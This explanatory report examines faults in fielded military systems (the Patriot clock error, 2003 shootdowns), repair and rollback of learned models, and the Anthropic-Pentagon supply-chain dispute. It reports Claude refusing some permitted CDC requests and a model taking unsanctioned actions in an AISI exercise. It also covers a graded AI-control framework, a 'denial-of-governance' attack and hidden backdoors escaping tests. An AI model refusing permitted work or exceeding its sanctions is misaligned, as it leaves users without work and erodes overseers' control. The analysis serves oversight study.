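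There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, so the total error after that time is

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s.

A Scud flew at about five times the speed of sound and covered several hundred metres in that time. The radar confirmed a target by looking for it in a small predicted area, called the range gate. As the clock error grew, the gate moved away from the missile.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Consequence |
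|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | Target off centre by 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | Shift reaches 50%, and tracking fails |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | Target outside the gate |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | The battery at Dhahran on 25 February |

The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend against Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf it stayed in one place and ran for days.

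The Army learned of the fault two weeks before the attack. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing the 20% shift after eight hours. The Israelis had collected the data with recorders attached to their batteries. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders had decided not to use portable ones because they feared a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly.

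Army officials thought the Israeli experience was not typical, but they confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. It reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army had spent five days on diagnosis and repair and ten on distribution. Officials attributed the distribution delay to arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

Restarting the system would have made the battery safe by setting its clock back to zero, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Even a restart every eight hours would have kept each battery out of action for less than five minutes a day. On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it didn't say how long that was. Officials had not used the Israeli data to work out when tracking would fail, although the shift grew in proportion to time, so 20% after eight hours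 meant 50% after 20. They assumed that no crew would run a battery for that long.

A restart would have put the Scud back inside the range gate, but the Patriot might still have missed it, since its success rate against Scuds in that war remains disputed. Even so, the case is a good reason to tell users exactly what to do as soon as a fault is known, even before engineers have a repair. An instruction to restart every eight hours could have been sent by radio, without waiting for an aircraft to deliver it.

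### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Commanders changed the procedure after the first shootdown, and that change contributed to the second.

On 22 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft also did not reply to the battery's electronic identification request, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. There were procedures for flying without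 the identification system, but the crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders then tried to give crews that extra time. Units put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode, so a battery could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. This account is from *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's efforts to improve operator vigilance after the shootdowns.

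Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the computers were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18.

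The commanders had added a human decision, but they had attached it to an order that sounded like an instruction to prepare. They had not made sure that everyone knew how the change would interact with the rest of the system. The change also did not address the causes of the first shootdown, such as the broad criteria and the silent transponder. Fixing those would not have prevented the second shootdown, however, because it began with interference.

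The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, then went further and barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to request approval, so Hawley judged that this took the Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Before the restriction, the Patriots had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense. The board rated eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

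The investigators also disagreed about how much needed repair. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports US Central Command's account that a failed transponder led the Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, and that the crew acted within existing rules. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, including those rules. Repairing transponders would address the cause given in the US account, but addressing the British findings would also take work on classification criteria, training, communications and flight routes.

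Agreeing on what went wrong may not lead to a repair. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that the problem never got enough support to be fixed properly. Lessons were also slow to spread. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the US military took more than 20 months to release its finding on the F/A-18. Hawley notes that the Army later added oversight and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades.

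### Repairing a learned model

The army tool's confusion of feet and metres is a fault in ordinary code, so a programmer can correct one line, check the calculations that use the height, and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

A mistake in the training set-up is harder to undo. Suppose a contractor's script labelled every truck photographed by one type of camera as a shed, and the contractor then fine-tuned the model on those labels. The contractor can correct the script quickly, but the model will keep the error because the wrong labels have already changed many of its weights. Those weights also help the model recognise everything else, so the contractor has to train it again, which produces a different model. *Beyond Learning* (2026) describes the usual ways of repairing lost performance (more training, task-specific data or changes to the model's structure) as unsuitable for rapid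 recovery.

Retraining can also disturb behaviour that nobody meant to change. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured this by declaring an update's scope (medical questions, for example) before training, then counting the answers that changed outside it. They tested language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions. When they trained small sets of extra weights to add a subject or a policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers fell inside the declared scope.

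Little of this showed up in average scores. One model's medical update changed 9.9% of its answers on other subjects, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong, but its accuracy on those subjects rose by only 1.1 percentage points. If a repair changed the army tool's judgements at a similar rate, it would affect about 40 of the 400 objects on a busy shift, most of them unrelated to the faulty camera. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because ranking vehicles is a different task from answering multiple-choice questions.

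General upgrades cause similar trouble. Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive releases of small open models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 121 and 296, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of those. *Alteron* (2026) tested a text classifier through three successive updates and flagged 16 regressions (behaviour that had got worse), 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

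The programme office therefore has to retest the whole tool, including the parts that worked. Retesting is slow even for conventional software. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, the Army began a user test of one Patriot software version in May 2012 and ended it in January 2013 with a second regression test. With a learned model, the programme office also has to restart its count of clean trials from zero.

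Approval has to be repeated too, unless the authorities have agreed in advance what may change. Civilian regulators have started to allow such agreements. Usama and Qadir cite two examples. The EU's AI Act requires no new assessment for changes that the developer specified in the original one, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts similar plans for medical devices. Neither scheme covers weapons, but a defence ministry could adopt the idea for narrow repairs. It would need evidence that each repair had stayed within its declared limits.

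Usama and Qadir found a way to produce such evidence for some systems. During retraining, they also trained the new model to reproduce the old model's decisions on a broad set of unlabelled inputs. A few hundred to a few thousand further inputs were then enough to certify that at most 5% of the decisions outside the declared scope had changed. This test only compares the two models, so nobody has to supply the right answers, and it takes much less work than scoring thousands of rankings by hand.

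For the army tool, however, a 5% limit would still allow changes to up to 20 of the 400 objects. The test also fails for systems that write free text. When Usama and Qadir processed the same chat requests in different batches, 11% to 21% of the replies changed in substance, although the model was the same. An agent that writes plans could not get such a certificate, so each retraining would need a full review.

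### Counting faulty outputs

A programme office can estimate how much damage a slow repair allows:

faulty outputs = units × uses per hour × error rate × hours until repair.

If 200 units each use a tool five times an hour, and the fault spoils one output in 1,000, the army gets one faulty output an hour. With 72 hours until repair, that makes

200 × 5 × 0.001 × 72 = 72 faulty outputs.

Even a rare fault can become likely to cause harm when it has many chances to occur. The Defense Science Board made this point about Patriot operations in 2003, when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over some 60 batteries. There were millions of possible occasions for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very low failure rate could have led to a shootdown.

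The office can lower the total without a faster repair.

| What the army does | Units affected | Hours in use | Expected faulty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the tool everywhere until the repair arrives | 200 | 72 | 72 |
| Switches it off everywhere after 6 hours | 200 | 6 | 6 |
| Had given the update to only 10 units | 10 | 72 | 3.6 |
| Had given it to 10 units and switches it off after 6 hours | 10 | 6 | 0.3 |

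The formula assumes a constant error rate, but the Patriot's error at Dhahran grew from negligible in the first hours after a restart to large enough to prevent tracking altogether after about 20 hours. Errors can also cluster. If the army tool fails only on one type of launcher, a unit facing that launcher may receive most of the 72 faulty rankings and the other 199 units almost none. The formula also gives every faulty output the same weight, whether the tool misplaces a shed or misses a launcher.

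### Gradual releases and rollback

Releasing an update to a few units first limits the exposure, but rare faults then take longer to appear. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the army needs about 3,000 uses for a 95% chance of at least one faulty output. Ten units take 60 hours to reach that number, while 200 units take three. Somebody must also recognise the output as faulty. The release schedule should therefore depend on how many outputs people have checked, not on a fixed waiting period. With ten units, a day would be too short.

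An urgent repair is different because the units waiting for it keep using the faulty version. A gradual release at Dhahran would have left more batteries with the old software. The Army could have acted both quickly and cautiously by ordering regular restarts everywhere while it tried the new software on a few batteries. Some batteries would also have avoided an interruption, since installing each new version meant shutting the Patriot down for at least one to two hours, and the Army modified the software six times during that war.

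Rollback, or returning to an earlier version known to work, is often the quickest remedy when an update causes the fault. In the army tool, rollback would remove the confusion of feet and metres before anyone had found the faulty line. The cloud host must keep the earlier model together with the code, settings and standing instructions that worked with it, because an old model may fail with new code. The supplier must also allow the old version to run, so the contract should provide for this.

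Rollback doesn't help with a fault that was there from the start, like the Patriot's clock. It can also bring back errors and security weaknesses that the update had removed. It doesn't correct what people have already done with the bad outputs, either. If commanders planned six patrols from faulty rankings, somebody has to use the logs to find those patrols and warn them.

Sheng and Lu tried a more selective remedy, in which software sends only risky inputs back to the old model. They looked for signals to identify those inputs, such as low confidence in the new model or a large difference between the two models' probabilities. No signal worked best for every task or pair of models, and the method remains a proof of concept. Like many backdoor scans, it also requires access to the models' internal values.

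### Stopping safely

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a fielded system that shows unintended behaviour, and Directive 3000.09 applies those principles to autonomous weapons. An off switch meets this requirement only if somebody knows when to use it and can act in time. Hawley writes that for about two decades air-defence systems had to remain under "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. Decision-makers often treated the presence of a person at the control station as enough. He warns that an automated system becomes fully automatic when its crew is inadequately trained.

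Designers also have to decide what the system does after it stops. A safe state is one in which it can do little harm while people work out what went wrong. For the army tool, this could be a blank ranking with an instruction for the analyst to sort by hand. A drone might hold its position, return to base or land, but any of these can be dangerous during a mission. A drone that lands may be captured, and one that returns may leave a patrol without warning of an ambush. An air-defence battery that shuts down is safe for friendly aircraft but leaves the people it protects exposed to missiles.

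Before they stop using a faulty system, units should therefore compare it with whatever would replace it. Without the tool, an analyst who opens 40 of the 400 objects at random has a 10% chance of opening any particular one. If the tool spoils one ranking in 1,000, most units would do better to keep using it while they wait for the repair. But a unit facing the one launcher that the tool always misses should switch the tool off. Headquarters can help by reporting which inputs the fault affects, so that units don't have to trust the tool either completely or not at all.

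If the integrator can remotely shut down all 200 copies of the tool with one command, so can an intruder who steals its credentials. Authentication reduces this risk, and so does requiring two people to approve a fleet-wide stop. Loss of contact is a harder problem, because an enemy with a jammer can stop a drone that shuts down when it loses its signal, and can prevent the owner from stopping one that carries on. A reasonable compromise is to set separate rules for each function, so that a drone out of contact may navigate home but may not attack.

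### Practising the fallback

A fallback works only if people can still do the work. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), which covers an Army briefing, reports that the Army had spent 12 years training Patriot control officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track all aircraft had atrophied. In 2003 the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles among tens of thousands of friendly flights.

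Hawley expects operators of automated systems to lose basic skills as they practise less, and to need longer to take over when something goes wrong. Simulators help only partly, because planners find it hard to recreate the extreme situations where people most need to intervene. He also criticises routine drills that certify crews without teaching them to question the system.

A unit using the army tool could sort by hand for one unannounced shift a month. The exercise would show how many objects the analysts can open and which they should open first, such as new objects close to a patrol route. It would also show whether anyone can find the original images without the tool. A programme office should include this time in the tool's cost, because a busy unit will otherwise drop the exercise.

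### Restoring control by degrees

Hawley's main complaint about the Patriot's automatic mode was that it was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a framework that would reduce an AI agent's freedom in stages. Software calculates a Control Quality Score from six measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

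- how closely the agent's reading of its orders matches what the operators meant
- how far a correction actually changes its behaviour
- how closely its confidence in its assessments matches the operator's
- how much it has left of its budget for irreversible actions
- how recently an operator confirmed its status
- what share of a group of agents responds properly

The overall score is the lowest of the six, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part.

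| Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Continue the mission normally |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Continue, with more frequent status checks and small test commands |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Take reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Protect itself and hold position, with authorisation for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Carry out a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base |

Software outside the agent enforces these limits by removing its tools, so the agent cannot reason its way around them. Operators can also order a "belief reset", which discards assessments based on a suspect source and rebuilds them from approved ones. Like restarting the Patriot, this clears something that has built up during operation. A full reset also erases whatever the agent learned correctly during the mission.

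Sahoo's paper does not test the framework. It illustrates it with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. An adversary feeds them false sensor data, and one drone carries out only 40% of a correction. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.58, the operator resets the drone's assessments, and the score recovers to 0.86 after 45 minutes. Sahoo chose these numbers to show how the parts fit together, and acknowledges that the measures need calibration and that operators may be overloaded.

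The invented mission shows why calibration matters. Sahoo divides the drone's 40% compliance by a target of 60%, which gives a score of 0.67. The alert threshold is 0.6, so a drone that failed to carry out most of an order would not have triggered an alert on this measure alone. The drones became restricted only because the score for another measure, the gap between the agents' confidence and the operator's, had fallen to 0.58. Scores elsewhere in the mission imply a target of 100%, which would have given the same compliance a score of 0.4, at the bottom of the restricted range.

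Sahoo also describes how an adversary could force the score down, a tactic the paper calls "denial-of-governance". False data could make the drones' own safeguards ground them, so the enemy would not have to defeat them. Because the score is the lowest of six measures, the enemy needs to corrupt only one. Sahoo suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random within approved limits. That would make the attack harder to plan, but commanders would also find it harder to predict when their drones will stop.

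The framework has a more basic limitation with programming errors. It measures whether an agent follows its operators and whether its picture of the situation matches theirs, and a faulty system can meet both conditions. The battery at Dhahran followed its crew's commands, and neither the crew nor the computer detected that the radar was searching in the wrong place. Its score would probably have stayed high until the Scud landed. Detecting such a fault requires an independent check of the system's outputs, like the Israeli recordings.

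A programme office could still try parts of the framework separately, such as limits enforced outside the agent and a cap on irreversible actions. The intermediate levels need the most testing with real crews. In 2003 a Patriot was also in an intermediate state, with its launchers on standby and its computer in automatic mode. The tactical director who ordered the launchers to ready either did not know or did not remember what readying them in automatic mode would do.

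## Restrictions and changes made by the supplier

When the army tool leaves objects out of its ranking, the analyst cannot tell whether a programmer made an error or the supplier trained the model to refuse to rank them. The integrator will want to correct an error as soon as it hears about it, but the supplier may have good reasons not to reverse a refusal it deliberately trained into the model.

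### How a supplier keeps power over a fielded model

A supplier can limit a model through the contract, training, new versions and the servers that run it. Whether the supplier can do so during an operation depends largely on how the government has set up the system. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the department ran Anthropic's model, Claude. Much of her account comes from two Anthropic executives, who have an interest in the case, but the government offered no evidence to contradict it.

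A contract limit can make a commander or a contractor hesitate, but it cannot stop a model during an operation. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work listed things the department agreed not to do with Claude, but the company had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see how the department used the model. The supplier and the government may also interpret a limit differently when a case comes up that neither foresaw.

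If a supplier has to approve exceptions to its limits, it can become involved in military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had on 4 December 2025 described an arrangement in which the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. Such a call could easily take longer than the minute or so that the Patriot crew had to decide before it shot down the Tornado in 2003. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

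A model can refuse a request without the supplier doing anything at the time, because the supplier decided months earlier what the model should decline and the model applies that training to whatever a unit asks. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial version, not Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security users. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with the solution.

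Buyers can test for refusals before fielding a model, but rare ones are easy to miss. If testers send a model 3,000 realistic requests and it refuses none, the refusal rate could still be as high as 0.1% by the 3/*n* bound. At that rate, an operation that sent 500 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. A staff officer whose request for a summary is refused can rephrase it, but software that passes the model's answer straight to another program may be unable to. In the army tool, a refusal to assess an object might show up only as a low rank.

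A new version of a model can refuse tasks that the old one accepted, but Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. The model is static, so changing it means training a complete replacement. Before a new model is used on Pentagon systems, cloud companies and the department test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and the department decides when to deploy the model. The army tool's supplier had more power, because the cloud host installed the supplier's new version overnight.

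A supplier can intervene fastest when it runs the servers. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and, in some cases, intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot affect what the model does. Once Claude is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.

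| Supplier's lever | Can the supplier act during an operation? | Can the buyer see it coming? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract limit | Only by objecting or withholding an exception; the model keeps running | Yes, in the text, though the parties may read it differently |
| Trained-in refusal | It does not need to, since the model may refuse at any moment | Partly, through testing; rare refusals can escape notice |
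| New version | Yes, if the host installs versions automatically; no, if the buyer approves each one | Yes, if the buyer tests before installing |
| Control of hosting | Yes, within minutes, if the supplier runs the servers; otherwise no | Seldom, unless the contract requires notice |

This evidence suggests that Anthropic had less power over a running system than many commercial suppliers have. The dispute was mostly about the contract and what the company might train into its next model.

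### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon added Claude Gov in March 2025. By January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200m in July 2025.

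In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) adds that the department wanted this to cover even the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two old ones, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably enough, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

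On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the clause compulsory in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to a general rule. Yet the Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The parties were arguing about who should decide how Claude could be used, which is harder to settle than a disagreement over a particular mission.

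Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft language with Michael for three months. Their emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He then said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

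These threats do not fit together well, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably.

### The designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with a military contract from using Claude for its payroll.

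The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all commercial activity. The Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By the government's own reading, the designation therefore left open one way a hostile supplier might do harm.

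Most of the paperwork came after the announcement. Michael's four-page memorandum, dated 2 March, contains all of the government's risk analysis. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations, and that the department would be running a "black box" that might hide biases or backdoors. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further as the company dealt with the department "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

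Michael also cited an incident in which Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He later explained that an unnamed executive had commented to a software vendor. He did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

Hegseth signed the formal determination that Anthropic was a supply chain risk on 3 March. No American company had received this designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon then began removing Claude from its systems, which was also difficult.

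Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief, the case before the D.C. Circuit (the federal appeals court in Washington) concerns 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The California case concerns 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which applies only to the Pentagon's national security systems.

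### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. By then the government had dropped the most alarming part of Michael's memorandum. It no longer claimed to have evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and it conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other opaque AI models. Its remaining argument was that it feared future versions of Claude and had lost trust in the company.

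The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave two answers to the concern about future versions. First, the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and the government had produced no evidence that the tests would miss a planted weakness. Second, the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so concern about the next one could not justify acting without notice. The second answer is more convincing. The government's failure to challenge the tests settled the matter in court, but research on backdoors gives little reason to think that prompting a model with expected tasks would reveal a deliberately hidden trigger. This limitation of the tests applies equally to every supplier's model.

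The statute, Section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, which do not include a company openly stating its terms and refusing to change them. Hegseth also had to determine that less intrusive measures were unavailable and explain this to Congress. He declared that they were unavailable, but she found no sign that anyone had considered them. An obvious one was to switch to another supplier and accept Amodei's offer to help with the change.

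She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and rhetoric in his post, Michael had cited its dealings with the press in his memorandum, and the announcements came a day after Amodei's public refusal. The government had argued in its own brief that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. She reasoned that, if so, signing would not have removed the risk, and the refusal to sign could not explain the designation.

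Hegseth's ultimatum makes that last argument weaker than it looks. He had said on 24 February that he would designate the company if it did not accept the clause, which suggests that accepting it would have averted the designation. This supports the government's claim that it acted over a contract term and not over speech, but it weakens the claim that the designation addressed a danger of sabotage, because a company intent on sabotage would still be dangerous after accepting the clause.

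Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before barring it from federal work. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had leaned towards the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI procurement during an active conflict, as MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can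 Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The outcome depended heavily on a few words of the 2018 act, which covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation.

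Anthropic argued that "manipulate" required a bad motive because it appeared in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority disagreed. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, in the majority's view, manipulating something does not always imply bad intent, and the act is concerned with what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons. Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority considered that training a manipulation.

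The majority also thought the Pentagon had good reason for concern. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas pointed out that trained restrictions had already stopped Claude from carrying out some government users' requests, and mentioned the disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation. Because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

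Henderson thought the majority had read the act far too broadly. She wrote that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the ruling, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk designation as a national security threat. The summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reverses her view as MeriTalk quotes it, stating that she argued Anthropic did fall within the act's definition.

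| Issue | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes; the law targets covert, hostile acts | No; openly training in a restriction can be enough |
| Main technical finding | Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model | Anthropic can restrict a model by training it |
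| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The rulings are compatible as readings of two different statutes. The technical findings are also compatible, because a company may be unable to change a deployed model but still able to train restrictions into its successor. However, the judges drew opposite conclusions about the Constitution from largely the same events.

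The majority's prediction is the weakest part of its reasoning. For Pentagon work, the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and the one refusal that Lin describes in any detail involved a civilian agency using the commercial version. It is reasonable to suspect that a company that trains refusals into one product may train them into another, but the same reasoning would support designating any major supplier, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. When a supplier announces its limits, testers at least know what to look for.

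For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work, while other agencies may use it. Advice written between the two rulings can mislead contractors. For example, a law firm states in a note on Mondaq that the designation is no longer in effect, which is true only of the designation under § 3252.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider the panel's decision. In the petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company says the panel ignored evidence of retaliation and turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also says the secretary bypassed the law's safeguards on notice and response. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question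 of broad importance (Foretek, 2026).

The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) thinks in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the court is willing to do this, but judging how likely it is would also require knowing how many similar panel rulings it left alone.

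### A commander's need for certainty

The best argument for "all lawful uses" is about planning and has little to do with sabotage. Suppose a ship's defences use a model to tell attacking drones from civilian aircraft. When dozens of drones arrive together, the crew might let the system fire without approving each shot. One person might call this a fully autonomous weapon, and another a supervised defence of the kind that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review. The crew has to know before the attack which description applies, and it cannot plan around a supplier's later opinion of what the contract meant.

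Using several suppliers would make this worse. If a force bought models from ten companies and each company set two limits in its own wording, officers would have to learn 20 private rules on top of the law of war. An integrator that combined three of the models in one platform would also have to work out which limits applied to the combined output.

Supplier restrictions also raise a question of accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, and Congress can forbid a use of AI by statute, but neither voters nor Congress appoint a company's chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this point after the April ruling, saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

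This argument supports refusing to buy a restricted model, but it gives much less support to barring the company from unrelated business. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. The government also gave little evidence that Anthropic's two limits had caused trouble. They had applied for about two years, and Michael named no operation that they had stopped.

What counts as "lawful" use can also change. Much of what restrains autonomous weapons in the United States is department policy, which the executive can rewrite without Congress, and in June 2026 the president ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. A supplier that accepts all lawful uses today is therefore accepting uses that the department may not permit until next year. This flexibility helps commanders, but it requires a supplier that doubts its model's reliability to agree to tasks nobody has yet described.

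### What the supplier knows about its model

A supplier sees its model fail on far more tasks than any one customer does. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess military operations. A programme office cannot easily gain that knowledge from a month of its own testing.

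Later evidence suggests that Anthropic was right not to promise that its models would stay within their orders when working alone. Its Mythos 5 model took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July exercise. That exercise was a cybersecurity test, so it gives little evidence of how well an older Claude model would choose targets.

But the supplier also lacks information. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and may not know which sensors, rules and human checks surround its model. A model too unreliable to select targets alone might be safe as one of several checks on a target that a person has chosen. The department knows more about the surrounding system, so each side has information that the other needs.

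Reliability also explains the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a technical concern, but its larger objection was that the law had not kept up with AI. A software company has no special expertise on that question. The company also told the court that dropping limits it considered essential would contradict its "deeply held values".

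The difference matters to a buyer because better test results can persuade a supplier to lift a restriction based on reliability, but not one based on values. Before signing, the programme office for the army tool could ask its supplier why each restriction exists and what evidence would justify lifting it. If the supplier says no evidence would, the office knows it must accept the restriction permanently or find another supplier.

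### Whether punishment deters safeguards

The designation may also have discouraged other suppliers from speaking about their own limits. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions could chill debate among the people who best understand how the technology might go wrong. Trade associations for government contractors said their members feared being treated the same way, without any findings or process.

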